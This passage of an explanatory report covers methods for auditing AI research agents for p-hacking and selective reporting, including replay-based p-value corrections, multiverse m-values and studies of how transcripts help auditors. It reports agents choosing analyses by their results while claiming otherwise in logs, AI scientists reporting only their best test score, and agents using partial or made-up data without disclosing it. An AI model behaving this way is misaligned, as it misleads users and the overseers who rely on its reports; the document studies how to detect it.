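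Comparing two agents takes many more datasets than testing one against a fixed rate, because both rates are uncertain. An auditor needs about 435 datasets per agent to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Running both agents on the same datasets may reduce this number, since both then face the same chance patterns.

### Ranking agents and reading their transcripts

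An auditor can use the excess to decide which transcripts to read first. The comparison can cover language models, prompts or harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs its code). It is best to change only one of these at a time.

In the following invented example, an auditor tests two models with two prompts. Each combination gets its own 200 planted-null datasets, so E is 10 in every row.

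| Model and prompt | Significant results | O/E | Binomial p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, "compelling finding" | 58 | 5.8 | Below 0.0001 |
| Model B, "compelling finding" | 31 | 3.1 | Below 0.0001 |
| Model B, neutral question | 19 | 1.9 | 0.006 |
| Model A, neutral question | 11 | 1.1 | 0.42 |

Asking for a compelling finding greatly increases the number of false positives from model A. With the neutral question, only model B has a significant excess, but the difference between the two models is not significant (p = 0.13). These results therefore do not show that model A is more reliable than model B on the neutral question.

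The auditor would start with the 58 significant runs in the first row. Suppose that in eight of them, the agent reported the first test it ran and made no choices after seeing results. These may be ordinary false positives, since an honest agent would produce about ten. In the other 50, the agent ran several non-significant tests before the one it reported. The auditor can examine those runs for undisclosed tests and for changes to the covariates, sample or coding.

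The auditor should also read a random sample of the 142 non-significant runs. If the agent searched just as hard for a significant result in those runs and found nothing, then it generally searches this way under that prompt. If those runs contain only one or two tests each, the agent may search only when it sees particular patterns in the data, such as a large difference in the first table of group averages.

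If the auditor then rewrites the prompt to reduce the excess, the next test should use new planted-null datasets. Trying several prompts on the same 200 datasets and keeping the one with the fewest significant results would make the chosen prompt look better than it is.

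## Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

Too many significant results across planted-null datasets can show that an agent searches for significance, but not how far to trust a particular finding. How far to trust it depends on what the agent would have done with other data. For a human author, this is mostly guesswork, because people can't forget the results and analyse the study afresh. An agent can start again with no memory of its first run, so an auditor can give it the same prompt with different data hundreds of times and record its choices.

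Gunsilius and colleagues use these replays to correct the reported p-value. The auditor needs the prompt, the agent's exact setup, the data and the code for the reported analysis. The calculation doesn't use the steps that led the agent to that analysis.

### The corrected p-value

Call the reported analysis q and its p-value u. The auditor then takes five steps:

1. Save the code for q and leave it unchanged.
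2. Draw many random subsamples of the original data, such as 200 of 2,000 participants, and run the saved code on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where q gives a p-value of u or lower, and an unfavourable group, where it gives a higher one.
4. Replay the agent on a set number of subsamples from each group, once per subsample, and leave it free to choose any analysis.
5. Record how often it chooses q again. Let a₁ be this share in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group.

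The matching method described earlier determines whether two analyses count as the same. The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

and the selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by u.

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03. In the replays, it chooses q again on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.069, and the multiplier is 2.3. The finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

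The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the effect is absent, p-values are uniform, so across 1,000 datasets q gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower in about 30. The agent reports q in 18 of those and in about 242 of the other 970. Readers would see q reported for about 260 datasets, and the p-value would be 0.03 or lower in 18 of them (6.9%).

Only the ratio of a₁ to a₀ matters. If a₁ were 6% and a₀ were 2.5%, the corrected p-value would still be 0.069. Even if the agent's choices vary widely from run to run, the p-value needs no correction as long as the variation is unrelated to the results. If the agent chooses q less often when it looks favourable, the multiplier is below 1, so the corrected p-value is lower than the reported one.

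The correction is exact when the two shares are known, as in the earlier example of an agent that picks the first of two analyses with probability 1 − p. Under the null hypothesis, it does so half the time overall, and with probability 1 − u/2 when that analysis's p-value is at most u. The multiplier is therefore (1 − u/2) ÷ ½ = 2 − u, and the corrected p-value is

u(2 − u) = 2u − u²

A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975 after correction, which is the false-positive rate calculated earlier. The corrected value is significant only if the reported one is about 0.025 or lower. An auditor would get the same answer from a₁ and a₀ alone, without knowing the agent's rule.

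### Why the auditor draws subsamples

The ordinary bootstrap generates new samples from old data by drawing participants with replacement, so some appear more than once. Duplicates may not affect a statistical formula, but an agent can read the whole file and might change its analysis because of them. Even a bootstrap sample of 200 from 2,000 participants would contain at least one duplicate more than 99.99% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw subsamples without replacement. Averaged over possible original datasets, such a subsample has exactly the same distribution as a new, smaller study.

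Another option is to simulate new data with no effect, but the null hypothesis for q rarely provides enough information to do this. For example, the hypothesis that the employment program doesn't change debt leaves open how the program affects the other outcomes, which could also influence the agent's choice of analysis.

Subsamples have a weakness of their own. They come from a dataset on which the agent has already chosen q, so they may share the chance patterns that attracted it. Smaller subsamples share less. If a subsample contains m of the n participants, and the agent would choose q on fresh data with probability ρ, this problem can change the probability of any choice by at most

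√[(m/2n) × ln(1/ρ)]

For subsamples of one-tenth and a probability of 0.25, the limit is 26 percentage points. The actual change may be far smaller, but this worst-case limit is too loose to guarantee an accurate correction at realistic sample sizes, so the evidence for accuracy has to come from simulations.

### When the correction is valid

For this method to work, the user must have fixed the prompt before seeing the data, because replays take the prompt as given and measure only the agent's selection. Suppose a user tries five prompts and keeps the one that tells the agent to study debt, because it produced a significant effect. The agent will then choose debt in every replay, and the multiplier will be 1, even though the user selected the result.

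The agent's selection also has to be stable across sample sizes, because the auditor measures the multiplier in small subsamples and applies it to a large sample. If the multiplier is larger in the subsamples, the correction is stricter than necessary but still valid, and if it is smaller, the correction is too weak. Suppose the program raises earnings. With 2,000 participants, the agent might lead with earnings unless the result for debt is exceptionally strong. With 200, the effect on earnings is hard to see, so the agent might lead with debt on a weaker result. The measured multiplier for debt would then be too low, and running more replays would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

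The agent also has to choose q again in enough of the reruns, because with too few matches the auditor can't estimate either share. The agent is more likely to repeat q when it is given a narrow question than when it is asked to find something interesting.

The agent also has to describe its analyses truthfully, and the reviewer has to match them correctly. If the reviewer misses the same proportion of real matches in both groups, the ratio stays the same, but false matches can distort it substantially when real matches are rare. For example, if the true shares are 10% and 0.3%, the ratio is 33, but wrongly matching 1% of the other analyses in each group would reduce it to about 8.

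Finally, the auditor has to sample independent units, such as whole countries in the immigration survey. Gunsilius and colleagues leave time series and spatial data for other work.

### The number of replays and the cost

Running the saved code takes little compute, so the auditor can sort thousands of subsamples before running any replays. The number of replays then determines how precise the corrected p-value is. In the worked example, 100 replays in each group would give it a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

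Dividing the replays unequally can help. The auditor first runs a small pilot to get rough values of a₁ and a₀, then uses

B₁/B₀ = √{a₀(1 − a₁) / [a₁(1 − a₀)]}

where B₁ and B₀ are the numbers of replays in the favourable and unfavourable groups. For the worked example, about 32 of every 100 replays should go to the favourable group. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, this rule reduced the number of replays needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five.

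They leave the pilot replays out of the final calculation because using the same replays to plan the study and to estimate the result can invalidate the interval. Similarly, an auditor who keeps adding replays until the corrected p-value becomes significant would be p-hacking the correction.

Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 to 640 replays per analysis in their simulations with agents, and 1,000 and 3,000 in their two applications. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 240 replays would cost about $400, 640 about $1,075 and 3,000 about $5,000. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different models and tasks.

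### Whether it works in simulations

To allow for the limited number of replays, Gunsilius and colleagues call a corrected result significant only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is below 0.05. They applied this test to three kinds of data with no effect:

| What chose the analysis | Data | Significant before correction | Significant after correction | Replays per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
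| A known rule | Six simulated outcomes | 22% | 4.2% | 200 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Simulated employment trial | 98.0% | 5.1% | 640 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Three published studies with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 240 |

The known rule, described earlier, usually reports the smallest of six p-values and sometimes a random one. Its exact correction can be calculated, and turns a reported value of 0.01 into 0.049. Across 400 datasets, replays on subsamples of 31 observations out of 1,000 led to the same decision as the exact correction 98.0% of the time. With 1,000 replays in each group, agreement rose to 99.8%, but the 95% intervals contained the exact value only 92.0% of the time, probably because the subsamples only approximate new data.

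The employment trial was a much harder test. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.25. The median multiplier was 19.

Even with 400 replays in the unfavourable group, a share of 0.31% means only about one match per analysis, so the estimates were very uncertain. In 19 of the 99 usable datasets, the agent never chose its original analysis again in either group. The correction can't be computed in such cases, so Gunsilius and colleagues count the finding as not significant. The corrected false-positive rate of 5.1% (5 of 99) depends partly on this convention. Without those 19 datasets, it would be 6.3% (5 of 80). With only 99 datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the main figure runs from roughly 2% to 11%. The correction clearly removed nearly all of the inflation,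 but the experiment was too small to distinguish a remaining rate of 4% from one of 8%.

For the published studies, the corrected rate was 8.8% for both the wellness program and ethical shopping, and zero for financial information for mothers. Each figure comes from only 34 datasets, so the differences may be due to chance.

A test could also reach a low false-positive rate by almost never finding a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues checked for this by making the program raise employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points. The corrected result was significant in 49.5% of datasets with the smaller effect and 87.9% with the larger one. A test of employment fixed in advance would have been significant in 78.8% and 99.0%.

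Some of this loss comes from the agent rather than the correction. The agent sometimes chose an outcome that the program didn't affect, and its chosen analyses were significant only 67.9% of the time when Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new data with the smaller effect. With the 240 replays per analysis used in the power experiment, the test was also stricter than intended. It gave false positives in only 2.0% of the datasets without an effect, and more replays would probably recover some of the lost power. Even so, a researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do better to specify it in the prompt than to let the agent search and correct the result afterwards.

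### The minimum wage and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues then corrected two findings from real data. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported that New Jersey's increase raised employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). On subsamples of 150 restaurants, it chose the same analysis again in 143 of 1,135 favourable replays (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). The multiplier of 1.72 raises the p-value to 0.043. The upper limit for the corrected p-value is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the stricter test.

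Two other models gave similar results. GPT-6.1-Terra gave a multiplier of 1.79 and a corrected p-value of 0.051, and GPT-6.1-Sol gave 1.98 and 0.053. GPT-6.1-Sol's own correction, which gave 0.70, is much stricter because it corrects for an agent that always reports its best test. The replays indicate weaker selection, because the agent also had a usual way of doing the analysis.

In the replays of GPT-6-Luna, Gunsilius and colleagues took each final analysis and changed only the measure of employment, or only whether it adjusted for the restaurant chain. The agent was between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose an option when that option gave the lowest p-value. But when another measure gave a lower p-value, the agent still chose its original measure, which excludes managers, 39% of the time. It seems to have chosen partly by default and partly by the results.

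The other finding comes from the policy brief on immigration described earlier, which GPT-6-Luna wrote for a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. The agent reported that a 10-point higher immigrant share was associated with 4.6 points less support, on a 100-point scale, for government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.012). Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent 1,000 times, each time on 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which gives a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.030, and its upper limit is below 0.05. The replays are good evidence that the agent chose its analysis by the results, although it claimed otherwise in the log, but the association remains significant after the correction.

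Both corrections are less secure than the simulations suggest. The subsamples contained more than a third of the restaurants or countries, compared with a tenth or less in the simulations, and the method's guarantee relies on this share being small. Much smaller subsamples were hardly an option for the country data, since a tenth of 46 countries is only four or five. The agent also chose differently with less data. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on all 46 countries, it chose the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs, but it did so in only 16% of the favourable subsamples. The method allows the overall frequency to change as long as the multiplier stays the same, but nobody can check the multiplier directly with one real dataset.

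### Placing a claim among other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis instead. Their m-value (short for "multiverse value") measures how unusual a reported claim is among the defensible analyses that someone could have run on the same data:

m = 2 × min[Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)]

Here t is the reported result, such as a z-score, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set. If 2% of the reference analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04. If reported claims were random draws from the set, their m-values would be uniform, and 5% would be below 0.05.

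They build the reference set with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they pooled the models logged by the agents with opposing beliefs and by 20 more agents given no belief. An AI reviewer then removed the models with major errors, leaving 4,392 of roughly 6,000. The set cost about $100, and an auditor can reuse it for any number of claims about the same question and data.

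The middle 95% of the results' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a researcher could have reported a strongly significant effect in either direction. Measured in effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Someone who read only one paper's confidence interval would therefore badly underestimate the uncertainty.

An auditor can apply the m-value to human research, because it requires only the data and the reported result. Miao and colleagues calculated it for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, and 13.5% had m-values below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had m-values below 0.05. One anti-immigration team's analysis had a z-score of −12.2, which corresponds to a p-value of practically zero, but its m-value was 0.03.

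Miao and colleagues consider this concentration of extreme claims consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may also reflect differences between people and agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. Miao and colleagues' formal test gives p-values of around 10⁻¹⁰ or lower, but it treats the 897 analyses as independent even though each team contributed about 21 on average, so the true evidence must be weaker. The agents may also have used the data file in which Gunsilius and colleagues later found errors, so the exact m-values could change.

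### How the prompt and the model change the reference set

The m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with a different model, GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 m-value threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the choice of prompts can still determine whether a claim looks extreme. For example, adding an extremely anti-immigration prompt would produce more negative estimates and make an extreme negative claim look ordinary.

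Bertran and colleagues show how large such shifts can be. They gave agents three questions: whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology. For each question, every agent received the same data and had to estimate the same quantity. The study used four language models and five prompts, which ranged from expressing scepticism about the hypothesis to telling the agent to maximise the evidence for it by any means.

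The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher under the most aggressive prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Results also differed considerably between models given the same prompt, especially for referees and programming. The prompt still affected results among the runs that the AI auditor accepted, so a reference set made only of accepted runs can depend on the prompts used.

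The choice of prompts could change the conclusion drawn from an m-value. Suppose 2% of analyses from neutral agents, and 30% from agents told to find support, are at least as favourable as a reported claim. The m-value is 0.04 with neutral agents alone. With equal numbers of both kinds of agent, 16% of the analyses are at least as favourable and the m-value is 0.32, even though the claim and the data are the same. An auditor should therefore choose the prompts and models before calculating the m-value, and publish them with the result. Bertran and colleagues likewise recommend disclosing the prompts behind any agent's analysis, along with the code and data.

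An auditor can also limit the reference set to analyses consistent with a paper's documented method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the referees, and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. The team's undocumented choices therefore made little difference, although its documented choices might still have been selective.

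### Where the measures disagree

The p-value, its correction and the m-value measure different things:

| Measure | What varies | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | The data | How often this analysis would give such an extreme result if there were no effect |
| Corrected p-value | The data, with the agent choosing again each time | The same frequency, among only those datasets on which the agent would report this analysis |
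| Selection multiplier | The data, with the agent choosing again each time | How much likelier the agent is to report this analysis when its result is at least this favourable |
| m-value | The analysis | How unusual the claim is among other analyses of the same data |

The immigration finding was ordinary even though the agent's selection was strong. Gunsilius and colleagues compared it with 811 analyses from 60 runs and found that about 12% had a z-score at least as negative, which gave an m-value of 0.23. An auditor relying on the m-value would see nothing unusual, but the agent was 2.42 times as likely to report the analysis when it looked this good. Other agents produced similar estimates, and an agent can select from similar estimates as easily as from varied ones.

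The opposite can happen when a user's prompt specifies an obscure measure of immigration and the agent uses it whatever the data look like. The multiplier is 1, so the p-value needs no correction for the agent's choice. But if nearly every other measure gives a weaker estimate, the m-value will be small, and a reader should ask why the user specified that measure.

A large m-value is not evidence that an effect exists. A typical claim about pure noise has a large m-value, and so does a typical claim from observational data when every analysis omits the same important control variable. The corrected p-value would not reveal the missing control either, because it assumes that the test would have been valid if the agent had chosen it in advance.

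Replays can also miss an agent that selects by direction alone. Suppose an agent reports an analysis whenever the estimate is negative, regardless of its size. If there is no effect, half of the estimates are negative whether the two-sided p-value is low or high, so a₁ and a₀ are equal and the multiplier is 1. The false-positive rate stays at 5%, but every false positive has a negative estimate, so ten such agents would appear to confirm one another. The auditor can detect this by also comparing how often the agent chooses the analysis again when the estimate is negative versus positive.

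## How much transcript access improves detection

Replays measure an agent's selection directly, but they require hundreds of runs and a working copy of the agent. Most auditors will have only a write-up and perhaps a transcript. One research team has measured how much the extra material helps, using machine-learning experiments by "AI scientists", systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper.

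Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the work at a research integrity conference in 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said two prominent systems had fabricated results, and had repeated an experiment but reported only the best outcome. The underlying results, from a 2025 preprint, are more mixed than in this account.

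### Two AI scientists and an artificial task

Shah and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, both open source. The task was to write a program that decides whether a string of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. Most experiments used 20,000 examples for training, 5,000 for validation (comparing and tuning methods) and 10,000 for a final test. Because the researchers had built the data themselves, they could check for four failures:

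- **Inappropriate benchmark selection** means choosing datasets that make a method look good. Offered 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest level 18% of the time, but 47% of the time when the prompt included the best known scores.
- **Data leakage** means letting test data influence training. Shah and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage of this kind, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.
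- **Metric misuse** means reporting whichever measure of accuracy is more flattering. When the prompt listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the other was higher. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse.
- **Post hoc selection** means choosing among completed experiments by their test results.

Post hoc selection is the closest to p-hacking. A test score should estimate how well a finished method will work on new data. If a system tries several methods on the test set and reports the best, its score is partly luck, like the smallest of several p-values. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%. The best of five independent scores will be too high by an average of about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and about 4.7 points with 100. The bias would be smaller if the methods tended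 to make mistakes on the same examples.

### Reversing the test scores

To find out whether the systems used test results to select experiments, Shah and colleagues took five completed experiments from each of 20 projects. In each set, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a copy of each set with the test scores in reverse order, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

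They showed both versions to the part of each system that decides which experiment to develop or report, and repeated this ten times per project. That gave 200 choices for each version:

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
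| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times, apart from random variation. Like a replay, the experiment reveals selection by changing the results and checking whether the choice changes.

However, a careful researcher who saw these reversed scores, with a method doing well in validation and badly on the test, might suspect a bug and choose something else. This could explain some of the movement away from the top experiment, but it does not explain well why The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst one almost half the time. The study also examined only the choice between candidates, so it does not show how many finished papers concealed other attempts.

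### The same auditor with and without the logs

Shah and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half of which contained it, and labelled them by hand to establish the correct answers. Some failures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create data leakage, for example, they edited the code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match.

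The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model from 2025. It returned a yes or no for each project, with a reason. In one condition it received the task description, a list of warning signs and the paper. In the other it also received the logs and the generated code.

| Failure | Caught with the paper alone | False alarms with the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
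|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With transcript access, the auditor's overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. With the paper alone, it did little better than chance, which is consistent with the experiment by Miao and colleagues in which reviewers passed most reports picked from a hundred analyses. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. An auditor can score well on F1 by raising many flags, and flagging every project would have scored 0.67.

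With transcript access, accuracy on post hoc selection rose from 53.5% to 70%. The auditor caught about twice as many cases but falsely accused about as many projects as before. Innocent projects can also contain many abandoned experiments, and the auditor may have mistaken some of these for selection.

The improvement is probably real, although the evidence is weaker than Shah and colleagues report. They give p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four failures. With 200 projects per condition, the published accuracies imply a p-value that small only for data leakage. It is about 0.001 for post hoc selection and 0.002 for benchmark selection, and both remain significant after correction for four tests.

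The auditor received the logs and code together, so the experiment cannot show which helped more. The logs were probably more useful for detecting selective reporting. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes an audit that reruns the submitted code and compares the score with the one in the paper. This can expose an invented score. *Scientist One* applied the audit to 60 papers from four systems and found at least one failure in every system used for comparison. But if a system ran twenty experiments and submitted the code for the best one, rerunning that code would reproduce the selected score.

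### How far the figures apply to p-hacking

All the projects came from two systems working on the same artificial task, and nobody has repeated the comparison with analysis agents and hypothesis tests. P-hacking could be easier to spot, because a transcript may list twenty p-values together, or harder, because the auditor has to decide whether two regressions test the same hypothesis and whether a new covariate was reasonable.

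The warning signs may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. For post hoc selection, the first three signs concern a test score much higher than the training and validation scores, and whether the paper explains or hides the difference. A system that chooses the luckiest of five similar methods would leave no such gap, so an auditor would have to rely on the fourth sign, that only the best of several experiments appears in the paper. Planted failures may also be more obvious than natural ones.

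Other features of the study could have raised the auditor's error rate. The published prompt for post hoc selection ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, a question apparently copied from another prompt. If the auditor received this version, some of its mistakes may have been answers to the wrong question. The auditor also gave a single verdict based only on reading. An auditor that could extract every test with a program and rerun the analysis with a suspicious choice removed should do better, as should a newer model, but neither has a published error rate for this task.

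### How many flagged runs would be guilty

Half the projects in the experiment contained the failure in question. In practice the proportion may be much lower, and then most of the runs an auditor flags can be innocent. Let π be the share of runs that are guilty, s the share of guilty runs that the auditor catches, and f the share of innocent runs that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged runs that are guilty is

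πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are guilty of post hoc selection, and the auditor performs as it did in the experiment:

| | Paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty runs flagged | 64 | 134 |
| Innocent runs flagged | 200 | 216 |
| Share of flagged runs that are guilty | 24% | 38% |
| Guilty runs missed | 136 | 66 |

Even with the logs and code, more than three in five flagged runs would be innocent. The auditor would classify 72% of runs correctly, compared with 80% if every run were simply declared innocent. For four in five flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 4%, with the auditor still catching as many guilty runs.

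These figures are imprecise because Shah and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on only 100 innocent projects. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 36%. From that uncertainty alone, the share of flagged runs that are guilty could be anywhere from 32% to 47%.

The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. A person who read all 350 flagged transcripts would see 134 of the 200 guilty runs, compared with about 70 in 350 transcripts chosen at random. Shah and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The calculation supports this recommendation, since the records help investigators, but it does not support automatically rejecting papers that a language model flags.

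Requiring two auditors to agree would remove many false alarms. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 90 guilty and 58 innocent runs, so 61% of the flags would be correct. But two copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Some mistakes come from outdated knowledge. In October 2025, the coding agent Claude Code audited the code for a submission to a conference for research by AI agents. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the submission as high risk, partly because the code calls "gpt-5" and "o3", which Claude Code flagged as nonexistent models. OpenAI had released both by then. The report's other main complaint, that the submission contained no experimental results, does not depend on this error, so a person who checked each reason separately could discard the false one and investigate the other.

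When users ask for a compelling finding, almost every run may involve p-hacking or selective reporting. If 80% of runs did, so would 91% of the runs an auditor flagged and 64% of the runs the auditor cleared. An auditor who already knew how common the problem was would learn little from either verdict.

### Evidence from audits of benchmarks

Researchers have also measured how much agents' records help in finding errors in benchmarks, the standard tests of what agents can do. These audits use an agent's attempt at a task to find faults in the task itself, such as ambiguous instructions or a grading program that rejects correct answers.

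*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, an auditor that gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software environment, and asks it to find inconsistencies. Many can be found without seeing an agent attempt the task. In one task, for example, the instructions named one heart-rate file but the reference solution opened another. Other errors are hard to see without an attempt, such as a grading program that rejects a correct answer because its rows are in a different order.

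On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 known errors (83.3%). When Tu and colleagues added the agent's program, its result and the grading log, it found one more (91.7%). BenchGuard's own audits had originally discovered all 12 errors, which the benchmark's authors then confirmed, so neither percentage measures what share of all the benchmark's errors it would find.

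On BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, the extra material helped some models and not others. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that only summaries of the transcripts were available for BIXBench, and take the difference between the two benchmarks as a sign that auditors need the details. This is plausible, since a summary could easily omit the failed attempt that exposes an error, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and one additional error is too little evidence to establish the cause.

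Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, likewise found more problems when their auditor read agents' transcripts as well as the task files. Some of the extra problems could be false alarms, so they compared one such audit with 21 errors that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. The auditor found 14 of the 21, and 58% of its 24 findings exactly matched one of the maintainers' fixes. It also reported problems in 11 tasks that the maintainers had left alone. Wang and colleagues checked seven of these tasks by hand and fully confirmed 8 of the auditor's 11 findings about them.

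Together, these studies make it likely that transcripts help auditors find many kinds of errors, but they don't give a detection rate for p-hacking. An auditor needs only one clear example to find a broken grading program, but has to compare everything the agent ran with everything it reported to find selective reporting.

### The cost of reading a long run

That comparison gets harder as runs get longer. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scientist that works on one dataset for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code in 166 data-analysis sessions, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports. A person who needed 15 minutes to check each session would take more than 41 hours to audit the analyses from one run.

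Kosmos links every statement in its reports to a paper or to the notebook containing the relevant analysis, which makes reported claims easy to check. Scientists who tried to verify 102 statements from three reports, without seeing the original code, judged 79.4% accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted findings.

Like the links in the earlier systems that connect claims to code, these links do not lead a reader to analyses that the reports leave out. If each of the 166 sessions tested one nonexistent effect, about eight would give a significant result by chance, enough to fill several reports with accurate descriptions of false positives. An auditor would have to look through all the sessions to learn that the other 158 had found nothing.

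Language models can do much of this reading, but their accuracy varies. Mohl and colleagues built automated scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared them with human judgements on 742 transcripts. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to notice unaided. They also missed some flaws, and their performance differed substantially between benchmarks, types of flaw and language models. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

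If an auditor wants to know only whether a problem is common, a sample of transcripts is enough. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and catches a share s of the cases. If the auditor finds none, the number of transcripts required is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05s)

This gives about 75 transcripts for a person who catches 80% of cases and 120 for a scanner that catches half, the numbers Mohl and colleagues use. At the 67% detection rate Shah and colleagues measured for post hoc selection, it gives 88. But with a false-alarm rate of 27%, an auditor would expect about 24 flags among 88 clean runs, and a person would have to examine and dismiss every one before concluding that there were no cases.

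If a program extracts the tests first, the auditor can limit their reading to the parts of the transcript around each change of outcome, sample or covariates.

### Comparing the available records

No published trial appears to have compared auditors reading human papers with auditors reading agent transcripts. Audits of clinical trials have counted undisclosed changes to planned outcomes, but these counts don't show what share of all selective reporting the audits caught. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret. If auditors did better with the agents' transcripts, the reason might be that agents search through possible analyses more crudely than people do.

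A clearer design would use the same agent runs for every group of auditors, giving some the write-up, others the write-up and final code, and others the full transcript. If the catch rates were 32% and 67%, as they were for post hoc selection, about 31 runs with p-hacking or selective reporting per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups. Distinguishing 60% from 70% would take about 360 per group. Measuring false alarms would also require runs with neither problem.

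Until someone runs such a trial, the comparison rests mainly on what each record contains:

| What the auditor wants to know | Paper alone | Paper and registered plan | Write-up and transcript | Agent that the auditor can replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which analyses did the analyst run? | Only those the paper mentions | Those the paper mentions, plus a list of what was planned | Those recorded in the session | Those in each new run, but not in the original one |
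| Which results are missing from the report? | Usually impossible to tell | Planned outcomes that the paper omits, usually without their results | Undisclosed tests, usually with their results | Not shown for the original run |
| Did a choice come before or after a result? | Only the author's word | Before, for choices that a dated plan specifies | The recorded order of results and changes | The recorded order in each new run |
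| Would other data have led to another choice? | A matter of guesswork | No, for choices that the analyst fixed in the plan and followed | Suggested by the order of events and the reasons given | Measured by how often the choice changes with the data |
| What can the auditor do about the p-value? | Correct for the tests the paper mentions | Accept it for a planned analysis, if the test is valid | Correct for the tests in the record | Correct for how strongly the agent selects on results |

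## What a transcript leaves out

A transcript covers one session, and only as much of it as the harness recorded. A run with no undisclosed tests or suspicious revisions can still be the result of heavy selection, because a user may have discarded other runs or the agent may have delegated the search to assistants with separate logs.

### Discarded runs

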